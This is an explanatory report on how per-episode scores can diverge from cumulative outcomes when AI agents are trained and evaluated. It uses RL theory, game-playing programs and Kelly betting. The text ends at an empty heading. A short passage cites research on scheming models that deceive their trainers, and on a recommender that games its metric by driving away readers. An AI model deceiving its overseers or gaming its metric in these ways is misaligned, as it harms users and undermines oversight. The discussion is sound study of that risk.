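# Per-Episode Success and the Cumulative Outcome in Training and Evaluating AI Agents

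## Episodes, scores and the outcome that matters

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as winning a game, trading shares, fixing a bug or answering a customer. Developers usually train and judge agents one *episode* at a time. An episode is a bounded stretch of activity, such as a single game or support conversation, that ends with a score and, usually, a reset. Users often want a longer-term result, such as winning the whole match or having a codebase that still works after a year of fixes. This report calls that result the *cumulative outcome* and the score from one episode the *per-episode score*. An agent's per-episode score can steadily improve while the cumulative outcome gets worse, and the mathematics of training makes it fairly easy to see when to expect this.

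### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and an algorithm makes the choices that earned high numbers more likely next time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, sets out the standard form. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment responds with a number, the reward, and a new state. Training looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected *return*. In the simplest case the return is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. Often a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

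G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a third reward of 10 counts for 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

When an episode ends, the environment resets to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual assumption that one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero, so a sum over all time equals a sum over the episode. Code can get the same result by discarding any reward that arrives after a "done" flag, as *Deep SPI* (2025) notes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) express the boundary as a discount of zero on the last transition, which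 removes all later rewards from the sum, whereas discounting within an episode shrinks them gradually.

The one exception is when a developer cuts a long task into pieces only to make training manageable. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the learner should then add the estimated value of the state at the cut, because the task has not ended there.

Agents built on language models train in much the same way. Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, trained one on a simulated retail help desk. A reset picks a task and sets up the shop's records and a simulated customer. The agent talks and calls software tools over many turns, and at the end a program checks the result and issues one reward for the whole attempt. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same task several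 times and computes for each attempt

advantage = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The update weights every token the agent wrote in that attempt by this same advantage. If two of four attempts succeed, each token in the successful attempts gets a weight of about +1, and each token in the failed ones gets about −1. In a preliminary run, the reward on validation tasks rose from roughly 0.25 to 0.44. But the formula only compares attempts at the same task, so it doesn't account for how an attempt affects the next customer.

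Episode boundaries are much less clear in deployment. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that deployed agents still work within one context window and then stop, while the whole task runs longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns against confusing an episode with a session, the continuous period in which a user and an agent interact. A session can contain several episodes, and an episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state.

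### Two objectives, and when they agree

Let xᵢ be everything that happens in episode i, and s(xᵢ) its score. Per-episode training optimises the policy for the expected value of s(xᵢ) in each episode separately. The user wants to maximise the expected value of U(x₁, …, xₙ), where the *combination rule* U turns the results of all n episodes into the cumulative outcome.

Maximising the expected score of each episode also maximises the expected value of U if U is the sum of the scores, no episode affects a later one, and the episodes share no budget. The expected value of U is then the sum of the expected scores, and each expected score depends only on what the agent does in that episode, so each can be maximised separately. Sutton and Barto make the same point about actions within an episode. If each action influenced only its own immediate reward, a myopic agent could maximise the whole return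 by maximising each reward separately. But actions generally affect later rewards too, and episodes generally affect more than their own scores.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a sum of rewards can express. They treat goals as preferences over histories and prove that a goal can be expressed with rewards and discounts if and only if it satisfies the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth about time. Without discounting, the fifth axiom reduces to additivity, which means that how much better one continuation is than another must not depend on what came before. If "what came before" is read as the earlier episodes, this gives a usable test of the adding-up condition. A best-of-five match fails the test because a fourth game can't change the result once one side has won three.

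Failing the test does not always do harm, though, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the games are independent and each is either won or lost, raising the chance of winning any one game never lowers the chance of winning the match, so training on single wins is fine. Failure does harm when a broken condition changes which policy is best, and this can happen in three ways.

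**A per-episode score can omit information needed to combine episodes into the cumulative outcome.** Suppose each episode yields some amount of two goods, and its score is the product of the two amounts because the user needs both. One policy always collects one unit of each good and scores 1. Another collects three units of one good, chosen at random, and none of the other, so it always scores 0. Over a hundred episodes, the second policy collects about 150 units of each good, while the first collects only 100. The scores don't reflect this because the product discards the individual amounts. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses a similar example to argue that policies should be judged by average totals when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate.

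A shared budget causes the same kind of omission. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, consider three workers who rotate daily among three tasks with a toxic substance. Their response curves put the danger point at a dose of 25 for a day and 400 for a month. This example treats both as hard limits and ignores the random noise in their model. Only the most skilled worker can do the dirtiest task within the daily limit, at a dose of 17.5. A scheduler that scores each day alone, without the running total, therefore gives that worker the dirtiest task every day, and after thirty days the worker's total dose is 525. To stay under 400, the worker has to spend at least nine days on other tasks, and on each of those days a colleague takes a dose of 28 or more, which is above the daily limit.

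**State carries over.** Files, money, stock and users' habits persist after an episode ends, and the agent's actions change them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Each episode's score may be accurate, and the total may be exactly what the user cares about, but the agent's actions in one episode still set the starting point of the next.

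**Information carries over.** What an agent learns in an early episode can help it in later ones. Suppose each episode is a single pull of one of two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. For a single pull, the safe lever is better because the unknown one averages only 0.5. An agent with two pulls and a memory should try the unknown lever first, then stay with it if it gives 1 and switch if it gives 0. This averages 0.5 on the first pull and 0.8 on the second, for a total of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for choosing the safe lever twice. A per-episode objective puts no value on what the first pull reveals. *RL²* (2016) instead trains the agent to maximise reward over a series of episodes in the same environment, with its memory kept between episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026)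 points out that such an objective creates a need to explore quickly, even without a separate reward for exploration.

### The button

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* contains about the smallest possible example of state that carries over. In each episode the agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing earns +1 now and takes 10 from the reward of the next episode. Over two episodes, starting clean, there are four possibilities:

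| Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | +1 | −9 | −8 |
| press | refrain | +1 | −10 | −9 |
| refrain | press | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| refrain | refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within any one episode, pressing scores exactly one point more than refraining, whatever happened before. An agent maximizing its total over two episodes refrains in the first and presses in the second, because the penalty for the second press falls in a third episode, outside that total. An agent that cannot tell which episode it is in does best never to press. With a longer horizon, the final press comes later, but its penalty is still left out. For a user with no end date, an agent that always presses loses 9 points per episode, while one that never presses loses none.

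Per-episode training reinforces pressing the button. Suppose the agent begins by pressing half the time, and the algorithm compares attempts that share a starting point, as GRPO does. After an episode with a press, attempts earn −9 or −10, and the average is −9.5. After an episode without one, they earn +1 or 0, and the average is 0.5. In both cases, pressing scores half a point above average and refraining half a point below, so every update reinforces pressing. The −10 penalty cancels out of the comparison because it applies equally to both choices. As pressing becomes universal, the average score falls from −4.5 to −9, and a developer watching the curve would notice something odd. But if every training episode starts from a clean reset, the penalty never appears and the average rises from 0.5 to 1, so the training run looks like a complete success.

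A reader of the essay objected that it seems very weird for an action to change the reward of a later episode. The reply was that the example is meant to break the independence of episodes. The essay's goal is agents that reliably press, on the theory that an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later has less reason to deceive its trainers.

The calculation above depends on the algorithm. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether training could produce deceptive models, discusses a case similar to the button, in which each day the agent either takes +1 for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent. Carlsmith thinks plain policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, learn to take the +1, because they reinforce whatever earned more from a given start but not the earlier choices that led to a good start. Carlsmith is unsure about the details, and an algorithm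 that measures reward against one overall expectation might also reinforce those earlier choices somewhat, at least early on. Krueger and colleagues found that some other methods sometimes learn to cooperate with their future selves in a game of this kind, even with a discount rate of zero.

Carlsmith therefore separates the "intuitive episode", the unit a developer has chosen to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actually punishes a model for ignoring consequences. To find the length of that span, a developer has to look at the update rule and preferably run a test.

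### Two neighbouring problems

Rewards that arrive late within an episode pose a different problem. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn their reward only after dozens of exchanges with the environment, and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones but doesn't distinguish between the decisions within an attempt. Working out which decisions deserve the reward is called *credit assignment*. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) train a model to give every step its own reward, and penalise the squared difference between the episode's score and the sum of those step rewards. To reduce computation, they estimate the sum from a random sample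 of steps. This can greatly speed up learning, but it doesn't solve the button problem. The step rewards have to add up to the episode's own score, so even a perfect version would assign +1 to the press, and no way of dividing that +1 between steps can account for a loss in the next episode.

A score can also be the wrong measure of success within a single episode. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces and may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. If the developer switched the agent off for good after one episode, the chess program would still have failed its user, but the button-presser would have done nothing wrong, because pressing the button does harm only in later episodes.

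The repairs still overlap. A developer can subtract the 10-point penalty from the score of the episode in which the agent presses. Pressing then scores −9 and not pressing scores 0, so ordinary per-episode training teaches the agent not to press. But this works only if someone knows about the later penalty in advance and can specify how it affects the cumulative outcome.

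## Writing down how episode results combine

Training or judging an agent for a cumulative outcome starts with writing down the rule that combines its episode results. Five simple rules cover many practical cases, and agents with the same average score can do very differently under them. Suppose each job has nine episodes, and two agents each succeed in half of their episodes. The first agent's successes are independent. The second agent has only one approach, which either suits a job or doesn't, so it succeeds in all nine episodes of half its jobs and fails in all nine episodes of the rest.

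| Combination rule | A plain case | Independent agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A help desk earns a fixed fee for each of nine tickets it resolves | 4.5 fees on average | 4.5 fees on average |
| Majority (first to five) | A player needs five of nine frames to win a match | 50% | 50% |
| All must succeed | Nine payroll runs must all be correct | 0.2% | 50% |
| At least one must succeed | An agent makes nine attempts at a proof, and a checker recognises a correct one | 99.8% | 50% |
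| Survival | A firm starts with three units of cash, gains or loses one each month, and closes if it reaches zero within nine months | 66% | 50% |

For n independent episodes, each with success probability p, the chance that all succeed is pⁿ and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators call these pass^k and pass@k, and a later section explains how to estimate them. Survival is the only one of the five rules that depends on the order of the results. A firm with two units of cash that gains three and then loses four has one unit left, but if the same loss comes first, the firm closes before the gain arrives. Some results, such as the yearly returns on a portfolio, multiply instead, and the next section covers those.

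The rule also determines what information an agent needs about earlier episodes. If the cumulative outcome is a sum and nothing carries over between episodes, the agent needs none. Under a survival rule, it needs to know how much cash is left, because a gamble that is sensible with ten units may be reckless with one.

### Frames and matches

A snooker match consists of frames, and each frame counts once, however large the winning margin. A best-of-35 match goes to the first player to win 18. Suppose the frames are independent and a player can only change p, the chance of winning each one. Let A be the player's chance of winning the match after winning the current frame, and B the chance after losing it. Then

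chance of winning the match = pA + (1 − p)B = B + p(A − B)

Winning a frame never leaves a player worse off in the match, so A is at least as large as B. Playing, or training, to win each frame is therefore enough here. Small advantages also grow over a long match. A player who wins 55% of frames wins about 72% of best-of-35 matches, and one who wins 60% of frames wins about 89%.

The difference A − B measures how much is at stake in a frame, and it varies widely within a match. In the final of the 1985 World Snooker Championship, Steve Davis won the first eight frames against Dennis Taylor. Taylor drew level at 11–11, 15–15 and 17–17, but he never led until he potted the last black ball to win 18–17. Between evenly matched players, the first frame is worth 14 percentage points of the chance of winning the match. A player who is 8–0 down has about a 6% chance of winning the match, and the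 next frame is worth 5 points. At 17–17, the frame is worth all 100. These differences don't affect how Taylor should have played, as long as trying hard in one frame didn't reduce his chances in the others.

Counting points instead of frames would have picked the wrong winner. Over the 35 frames Davis scored 1,829 points and Taylor 1,761.

The same reasoning holds when the opponent also chooses a strategy. In *Equilibrium play in matches*, Walker, Wooders and Amir (2011) studied matches that are made up of smaller contests, called point games, and that end with one player or the other winning. They proved that if a monotonicity condition holds (in essence, that winning a point leaves a player better placed than losing it), a player who plays the minimax strategy in every point game also plays a minimax strategy in the match. A minimax strategy does as well as possible against the opponent's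 best reply. A player who uses the minimax strategy in each point game can therefore ignore the score, except where the score changes the point game itself.

This result no longer holds when frames draw on the same stamina or time. Suppose that in a best-of-three match between equals, an all-out effort in the first frame raises a player's chance of winning it from 50% to 60%, but the resulting tiredness lowers the chance to 40% in each later frame. The player's chance of winning the match falls from 50% to about 45%. An agent trained only on the result of the current frame would still make the effort every time. Game-playing programs face this problem whenever several games share a clock or a computing budget.

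Tennis offers some evidence that good players ration their effort. A tennis game goes to the first player to win four points with a lead of at least two, and the loser's points count for nothing. In the 2019 Wimbledon men's final, Roger Federer won 218 points to Novak Djokovic's 204 and lost the match. *Rules create unequal rewards* (Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita, 2026) analysed 226,795 games by 178 professionals. Two of the women each won 39% of the points when their opponent was serving, but one won 30% of those games and the other only 22%. A player who won 39% of points at every score would win about 24% of games. The more successful player won 64% of points when leading 3–2 and only 29% when trailing 0–3, and the other player showed the opposite pattern.

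Across the whole sample, players who won more than 70% of their Grand Slam matches came closer to the best possible allocation than those who won fewer than half. Yoshizawa and colleagues interpret this as players saving energy for games they can still win. They argue that if players were losing heart when behind, the drop would be largest among the weaker players, and it isn't. This seems somewhat plausible, but they could observe only who won each point, not how hard anyone tried. They also acknowledge that their data can't establish that better allocation causes success.

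The result also fails when a player can learn about the opponent. Suppose a player's usual tactic wins 50% of frames. An untried tactic will win either 80% or 10% of frames against this opponent, with equal probability, and the player can tell which after one frame. The untried tactic averages 45%, so a player who cares only about the first frame avoids it. In a best-of-three match, however, trying it first and then keeping the better tactic raises the chance of winning the match from 50% to about 60%. Information carries over from one frame to the next, as in the two-lever example, but here the payoff is winning the match.

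### Unequal stakes in backgammon

Frames can also count for different amounts. In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board and off it. A normal win is worth one point. If the loser has not taken any pieces off, the win is a *gammon* and counts double. A heavier defeat, called a *backgammon*, counts triple. Before rolling the dice, a player can offer to double the stake, and the opponent must accept or concede the game at the current stake. The *doubling cube* keeps track of the stake. People play backgammon either for money, where every point has the same value, or in matches to a fixed number of points, where points beyond the target are worthless.

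Woolsey (1993), in *The Match Equity Table*, shows how to work out the value of each result in a match. Take a score at which the leader needs one more point and the trailer needs two. The usual tournament rules don't allow doubling in this game. Woolsey took the probabilities from a large database of matches:

| Result of the game | Probability | Leader's chance of winning the match afterwards | Contribution |
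|---|---|---|---|
| Leader wins | 51.00% | 100% | 51.0% |
| Trailer wins a single game | 38.22% | 50% | 19.1% |
| Trailer wins a gammon | 10.78% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to about 70%. The leader is tied after a single loss and loses the match after a double loss. Winning a gammon doesn't help the leader any more than a single win, because the leader needs only one point. Woolsey built the rest of the table backwards, starting from the scores closest to the end of the match, so he already knew the value of every possible next score.

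The table shows how much the best way to play depends on the score. At this score, the trailer's chance of winning the match is half the chance of winning the game plus half the chance of winning a gammon. Suppose a riskier style gives the trailer 1.5 percentage points fewer wins but 2 percentage points more gammons, with no change in the gammons lost. In a money game, this style would lose an extra 0.01 points per game on average, but here it raises the trailer's chance of winning the match by a quarter of a percentage point. According to Woolsey, this kind of risk-taking explains why the leader wins slightly more than half of these games.

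At some scores, even the average game result is misleading. When the leader needs two points and the trailer needs six, the trailer wins 58% of games and gains about a third of a point per game, according to Woolsey's figures, mostly because the trailer can use the doubling cube much more freely. Yet the leader wins the match 81% of the time. Comparing the two players by their results in such games would make the leader look like the weaker player.

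Woolsey assumed that 22% of the trailer's wins at the first score are gammons, and some players disagreed. Raising that figure to 25% only lowers the leader's chance from 70.1% to 69.4%, so the method doesn't depend much on it.

### Winning more games and losing points

Doubling can also make win rate and points won diverge in money games, where the points from each game are simply added up. Higgins, who was building a backgammon program, measured this in self-play and described the results in *Optimal Janowski cube life index revisited* (2012) and the blog posts leading up to it. Both sides used the same program to move the pieces and differed only in how they used the doubling cube. The opponent followed a standard formula by Rick Janowski. For the challenger, Higgins varied how much it expected the chance of winning to jump from turn to turn, and ran a million games for each value.

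At a setting of 11%, the challenger won only 44.2% of its games but gained 0.011 points per game, while at 5% it won 50.2% and lost 0.006 points per game. The standard error was 0.004 points, so the gain is fairly clear but the loss could be zero. (The post calls these games "cubeless", but that must be a slip, because the average cube value was about 2.3.) A higher setting made the challenger offer doubles earlier and concede sooner when the opponent offered one. It therefore conceded more games before the stakes doubled and won more games at doubled stakes. A player that wins 44.2% of its games breaks even only if its average win is about 26% larger than its average loss.

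The contrast was bigger in an earlier run, where Higgins tested a version of Janowski's formula that offered a double only when the opponent would do better to refuse. It won 58.3% of its games but lost an average of 0.09 points per game, because its average loss was larger than its average win. Higgins later found an error in the implementation of Janowski's formula that affected both sets of games. In a rerun with the corrected version, the win rate still rose as the average score fell.

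Learned agents also diverge when they are trained on different objectives. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used one algorithm to train two agents for the Chinese card game DouDizhu, rewarding one for winning and the other for points. In DouDizhu, one player competes against a team of two, and certain strong combinations of cards, called bombs, double the stake. When the two agents played each other, with results averaged over both sides, the points-trained agent won only about 44% of games but gained about 0.07 points per game. The agent trained to win played its bombs aggressively even in games it was going to lose, because its reward did not depend on the size of a loss. Zha and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the objective to match the scoring in actual use.

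The 44% strategies are better for a player who adds up points over many money games, but worse for a player who needs to win one game. In a longer match, neither statistic is enough, because the value of a point depends on the score.

### Handling the match on top of a single-game model

A developer of a match-playing program can either train it on single games and add the match afterwards, or make the match part of training. GNU Backgammon, a free program of world-class strength, does the first. According to Anthon, in *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*, its match play rests on a neural network for money games. *Janowski Formulars*, a note that reproduces many of the program's calculations, explains that the network estimates six probabilities, for winning or losing a single game, a gammon or a backgammon. They assume money-game conditions with no doubling. The program then calculates

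chance of winning the match = sum over the six results of (probability of the result × chance of winning the match from the new score)

The program takes the second factor from a table like Woolsey's. The manual now calls Woolsey's table obsolete and recommends newer ones based on simulated games from every score. To allow for doubling, the program calculates two extreme values, one assuming nobody doubles again and the other assuming every later double comes at the ideal moment. It then averages them, giving the second a weight of 0.68 in most positions.

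The same network can therefore play at any score, and its decisions can change greatly from one score to another. In a money game with no gammons and no further doubling, a player should accept a double if their chance of winning is at least 25%. *Janowski Formulars* works out an extreme case in a long match. The player needs 25 points, the opponent needs 24, and the opponent offers to raise the stake from 16 to 32. Refusing would give the opponent 16 points and leave them needing only 8 more, so the player should accept even with a 4.3% chance of winning.

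The six probabilities describe how a game usually goes under money conditions, so they can be less accurate in a match. A player who is behind in the match and needs a gammon plays differently, and so wins a different mix of single games, gammons and backgammons. Looking a few moves ahead reduces this problem because the program can choose those moves by their value in the match, but the estimates at the end of the search still come from the money network.

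Suphx, a program for Japanese mahjong, used the outcome of the whole game in training. On the platform where it played, a game has 8 to 12 rounds, and the players' total scores determine their final ranks. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) trained one version on the score of each round. For another version, it first trained a second network on the records of top human players to predict the final reward from the rounds so far, then rewarded the agent in each round for the change in that prediction. These rewards add up to the final outcome (see the section on training). Each version trained on 1.5 million games and then played a million games against three copies of a weaker agent. The version trained with predicted final rewards ranked higher.

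In the last round of one game, the agent had a large lead and a good hand. The version trained on round scores discarded a risky tile to try to win the round, which put its first place in danger. The version trained on predicted final rewards discarded a safe tile and kept the lead.

Both versions received the running scores as part of their input, so showing an agent the score is not enough. If the reward for a round is the same at every score, the agent gains little by using that information. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, though, because the prediction network also passed on information from human games that the other version lacked.

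The prediction network does much the same job as a match equity table. GNU Backgammon applies its table while playing, and Suphx used its predictions during training. A table works well in backgammon because a game has only six possible results and two numbers describe the state of the match. The developer can also change the match length or correct the table without retraining the network. Mahjong has four running totals and many possible round scores, so a learned prediction is more practical. Training on it also lets the agent adapt its whole style to the score, but the agent then needs enough practice at unusual scores and must be retrained if the tournament rules change. The two approaches can be combined, as Li and colleagues did by also writing one match rule by hand. It makes Suphx decline a winning hand in the last round if taking it would leave the program in last place overall.

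Training an agent to maximise its points in each round can be enough to win most full games, at least against weaker opponents. *Improving Bidding and Playing Strategies in the Trick-Taking game Wizard* (2022) describes an agent trained this way for the card game Wizard. It won 80% of 15-round games against three rule-based players, whereas four equally strong players would each win 25%. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on full-game results, so it doesn't show how much better such an agent might do. *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports strong results from single-round training, but lists full-game strategy as future work. It notes that an expert may defend a large lead, or even lose the last round on purpose to the lowest-placed player in order to finish first.

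### When every episode must be acceptable

In these games, the mistake was to judge each episode without regard to the total. The reverse mistake is to average over episodes when each one has to be acceptable by itself. Let G be the totals for one episode, such as its reward and its number of rule violations, and let u be a function that gives the value of those totals to the user. A developer can then maximise either of two quantities:

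utility of the average = u(E[G])

expected utility of each episode = E[u(G)]

Here E means the average over episodes. Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two are equal if u is a weighted sum, because averaging and weighting can be done in either order. They can differ when u has a threshold.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests the difference between the utility of average results and the expected utility per episode in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, killing a harmless animal is an easy way to get food but counts as a violation. The utility function tolerates one violation per episode with a small reduction in utility, but gives almost no credit for reward after a second. An episode with a reward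 of 34 is worth about 33 with one violation and about −2 with two. If two agents always earn 34, but one commits one violation in every episode while the other commits none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth, their averages are identical, so the utility of the average is about 33 for both. The expected utility per episode is also about 33 for the first agent, but only about 29.6 for the second.

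To train on the utility of each episode, Singh and colleagues rewarded the agent at each step for the change in utility and let it observe its running totals. They compared this agent with two others. One maximised a weighted sum of reward and violations. The other used a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training until their average number meets a limit. They tested each over about 2,400 episodes:

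| Training method | Average reward | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

On a plot of average reward against average violations, all the methods lie along the same curve, so these averages don't show that any method controls bad episodes better. The weighted-sum agent committed more violations overall, which explains part of the large gap between the first and last rows. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison because its average violation rate nearly matched that of the agent trained on each episode's utility. The difference between those two agents is smaller but in the same direction.

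Singh and colleagues also let a weighted-sum agent observe the same running totals. It still behaved like the other weighted-sum agents, so the improvement came from the objective, not the extra information. This fits the mahjong comparison, where both versions had access to the score.

Small differences per episode matter a great deal when every episode must succeed. If episodes are independent, the chance of completing a hundred without once exceeding the budget is about 67% for the first agent, 27% for the second and less than one in a million for the third. These figures come from one task in one game with three training runs per method, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. The gap was wider in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. There, 10% of episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian method. But that was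 a weaker test, because the agent had little to gain from using its allowance, and one training run collapsed.

Averages are still the right target for some constraints. If the limit is on total power use, an episode that uses little power offsets one that uses a lot, and Singh and colleagues recommend the simpler methods for such cases.

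## Scoring results that compound, from trades to portfolios

Every closed trade has a profit or a loss, so a developer might score a trading agent by its win rate, which is the share of trades that make money, or by its average profit per trade. The win rate can rank a losing agent above a profitable one. Average profit is a good guide if every trade risks the same sum. But if the agent stakes a share of its wealth each time, the results multiply, and an agent with a healthy average profit can lose almost everything.

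### Win rate and profit

Suppose a trader gains 1 on 90% of trades and loses 12 on the rest. The average result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, so a hundred trades lose about 30 even though ninety of them were wins. A trader who gains G on each win and loses L on each loss breaks even at a win rate of

L / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 12, that is 12/13, or about 92%.

A trader needs no skill to reach such a rate. If a price wanders at random with no trend, and the trader always closes the position when it is up 1 or down 12, 12 trades in 13 will win and the trader will break even before fees. If the trader closes at up 12 or down 1 instead, only 1 trade in 13 will win, and the trader will still break even. The win rate therefore depends heavily on where the trader closes the position. Training that rewards only wins would push an agent towards taking small profits at once and holding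 losing positions until they recover or collapse.

### Staking a share of wealth

A bet at even odds that wins 55% of the time earns an average of 10p per pound staked, so an agent that maximises expected profit should stake everything on every bet. After 200 bets, its mean wealth would be about 190 million times the starting amount. But it would lose everything unless it won all 200, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10⁵².

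To find a better stake, let f be the share of wealth the agent bets each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with w wins,

final wealth / starting wealth = (1 + f)ʷ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʷ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the growth rate per bet. Over many bets the share of wins, w/n, settles close to the true chance p, so the growth rate approaches

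g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Expected log growth is highest where its slope is zero, which means p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), or f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.55, the stake is 10% of the bankroll. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published this approach in 1956, and gamblers and investors call it the Kelly criterion.

| Share staked | Median wealth after 200 bets | Mean wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
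|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 times the start | 2.7 times | 86% |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 7.3 times | 74% |
| 20% | 0.97 times | 52 times | 47% |
| 30% | 0.04 times | 370 times | 22% |

The median run has 110 wins and 90 losses. At a stake of 10%, a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the twenty extra wins more than offset the losses from these pairs. At 30%, each pair multiplies wealth by 0.91, and the extra wins are too few to offset the losses. Mean wealth still rises about 370-fold because a few runs end with enormous gains. Roughly half of that mean comes from runs with at least 139 wins, which occur about once in 50,000 runs.

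Staking too much also reduces growth more than staking too little. Half the Kelly stake gives about three quarters of the growth rate of the full Kelly stake, while twice the Kelly stake reduces the growth rate to zero.

If a winning bet pays r for every pound staked, the same calculation gives

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

A negative answer means the agent should not bet.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a per-episode score can work again. If the bets on offer don't depend on the agent's wealth or earlier bets, an agent that maximises its expected log growth on each bet also maximises it over the whole series.

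The formula needs the true probability, however, and a real agent has only an estimate. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the expected growth of a bettor who sets stakes by Kelly's method with mistaken probabilities. If the odds are fair, meaning the bookmaker takes no margin, it is

growth = (distance of the market's probabilities from the truth) − (distance of the bettor's probabilities from the truth)

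The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities describes another. So a bettor's wealth grows in the long run only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. The 30% staker in the table could be someone who follows Kelly's formula but believes the chance of winning is 65%. Someone who believes it is 60% stakes 20% and sees almost no long-run growth. Bill Benter, who ran a computer betting system on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for errors in his estimated probabilities.

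### Whether growth is the right goal

Kelly's formula finds the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, but that doesn't mean everyone should want the fastest growth, as the economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades. He accepted that, over enough bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who always stakes a different share. But a person may also care how much poorer the Kelly bettor is in the unlikely cases where the other bettor ends up ahead.

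Suppose someone values wealth by its square root, so that quadrupling their money doubles its value to them. For a constant stake f, the expected value after n independent bets is

√(starting wealth) × (p√(1 + f) + (1 − p)√(1 − f))ⁿ

The stake that maximizes the bracketed term is best for any number of bets n. At even odds with a 55% chance of winning, it is about 20%. Kelly's stake of 10% is best for someone who values wealth by its logarithm, and a more cautious person, who values wealth by −1/wealth, should stake about 5%. After 200 bets, the person staking 20% has less money than the Kelly bettor about 78% of the time, but can be far ahead in the other cases.

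The physicist Ole Peters, the best-known advocate of what its supporters call ergodicity economics, disagrees with this way of setting up the problem. In one of his examples, a coin toss raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The mean grows by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, meaning that its average over many parallel copies differs from its average over time for a single copy. Peters argues that a person lives through only one sequence of tosses and so should maximise growth over time. On this view, the logarithm comes from the way wealth multiplies and needs no assumption about psychology. Where gains add up instead of multiplying, maximising growth over time means maximising the expected gain.

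Critics reply that expected-utility theory never assumed the two averages were equal. It weighs the possible results of a choice by their probabilities, whether or not anyone repeats the choice, and with a logarithmic utility it already leads to the choice Peters recommends in the coin toss. The long-run growth rate describes an endless series of bets, so it may matter little to someone who needs the money next year. Two people with the same wealth can also reasonably want to take different risks when facing the same gambles.

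The critics seem right that growth is one goal among several. The mathematics shows what each stake leads to, but the user still has to choose among the results in the table. Peters's warning is still useful to anyone who trains an agent on expected profit, because almost every run may end far from the mean.

The best stake also depends on who owns the results. A company with 1,000 agents could pool their money and divide it equally after every round. If each agent staked 30% on its own independent bet at the odds above, the pool's typical growth over 200 rounds would be close to the 370-fold mean. If all the agents made the same bet, the pool would do no better than a single agent. Copies of one language model may well make the same bets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency tournament in which every agent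 ran on the same model. Within a single hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token.

### KellyBench

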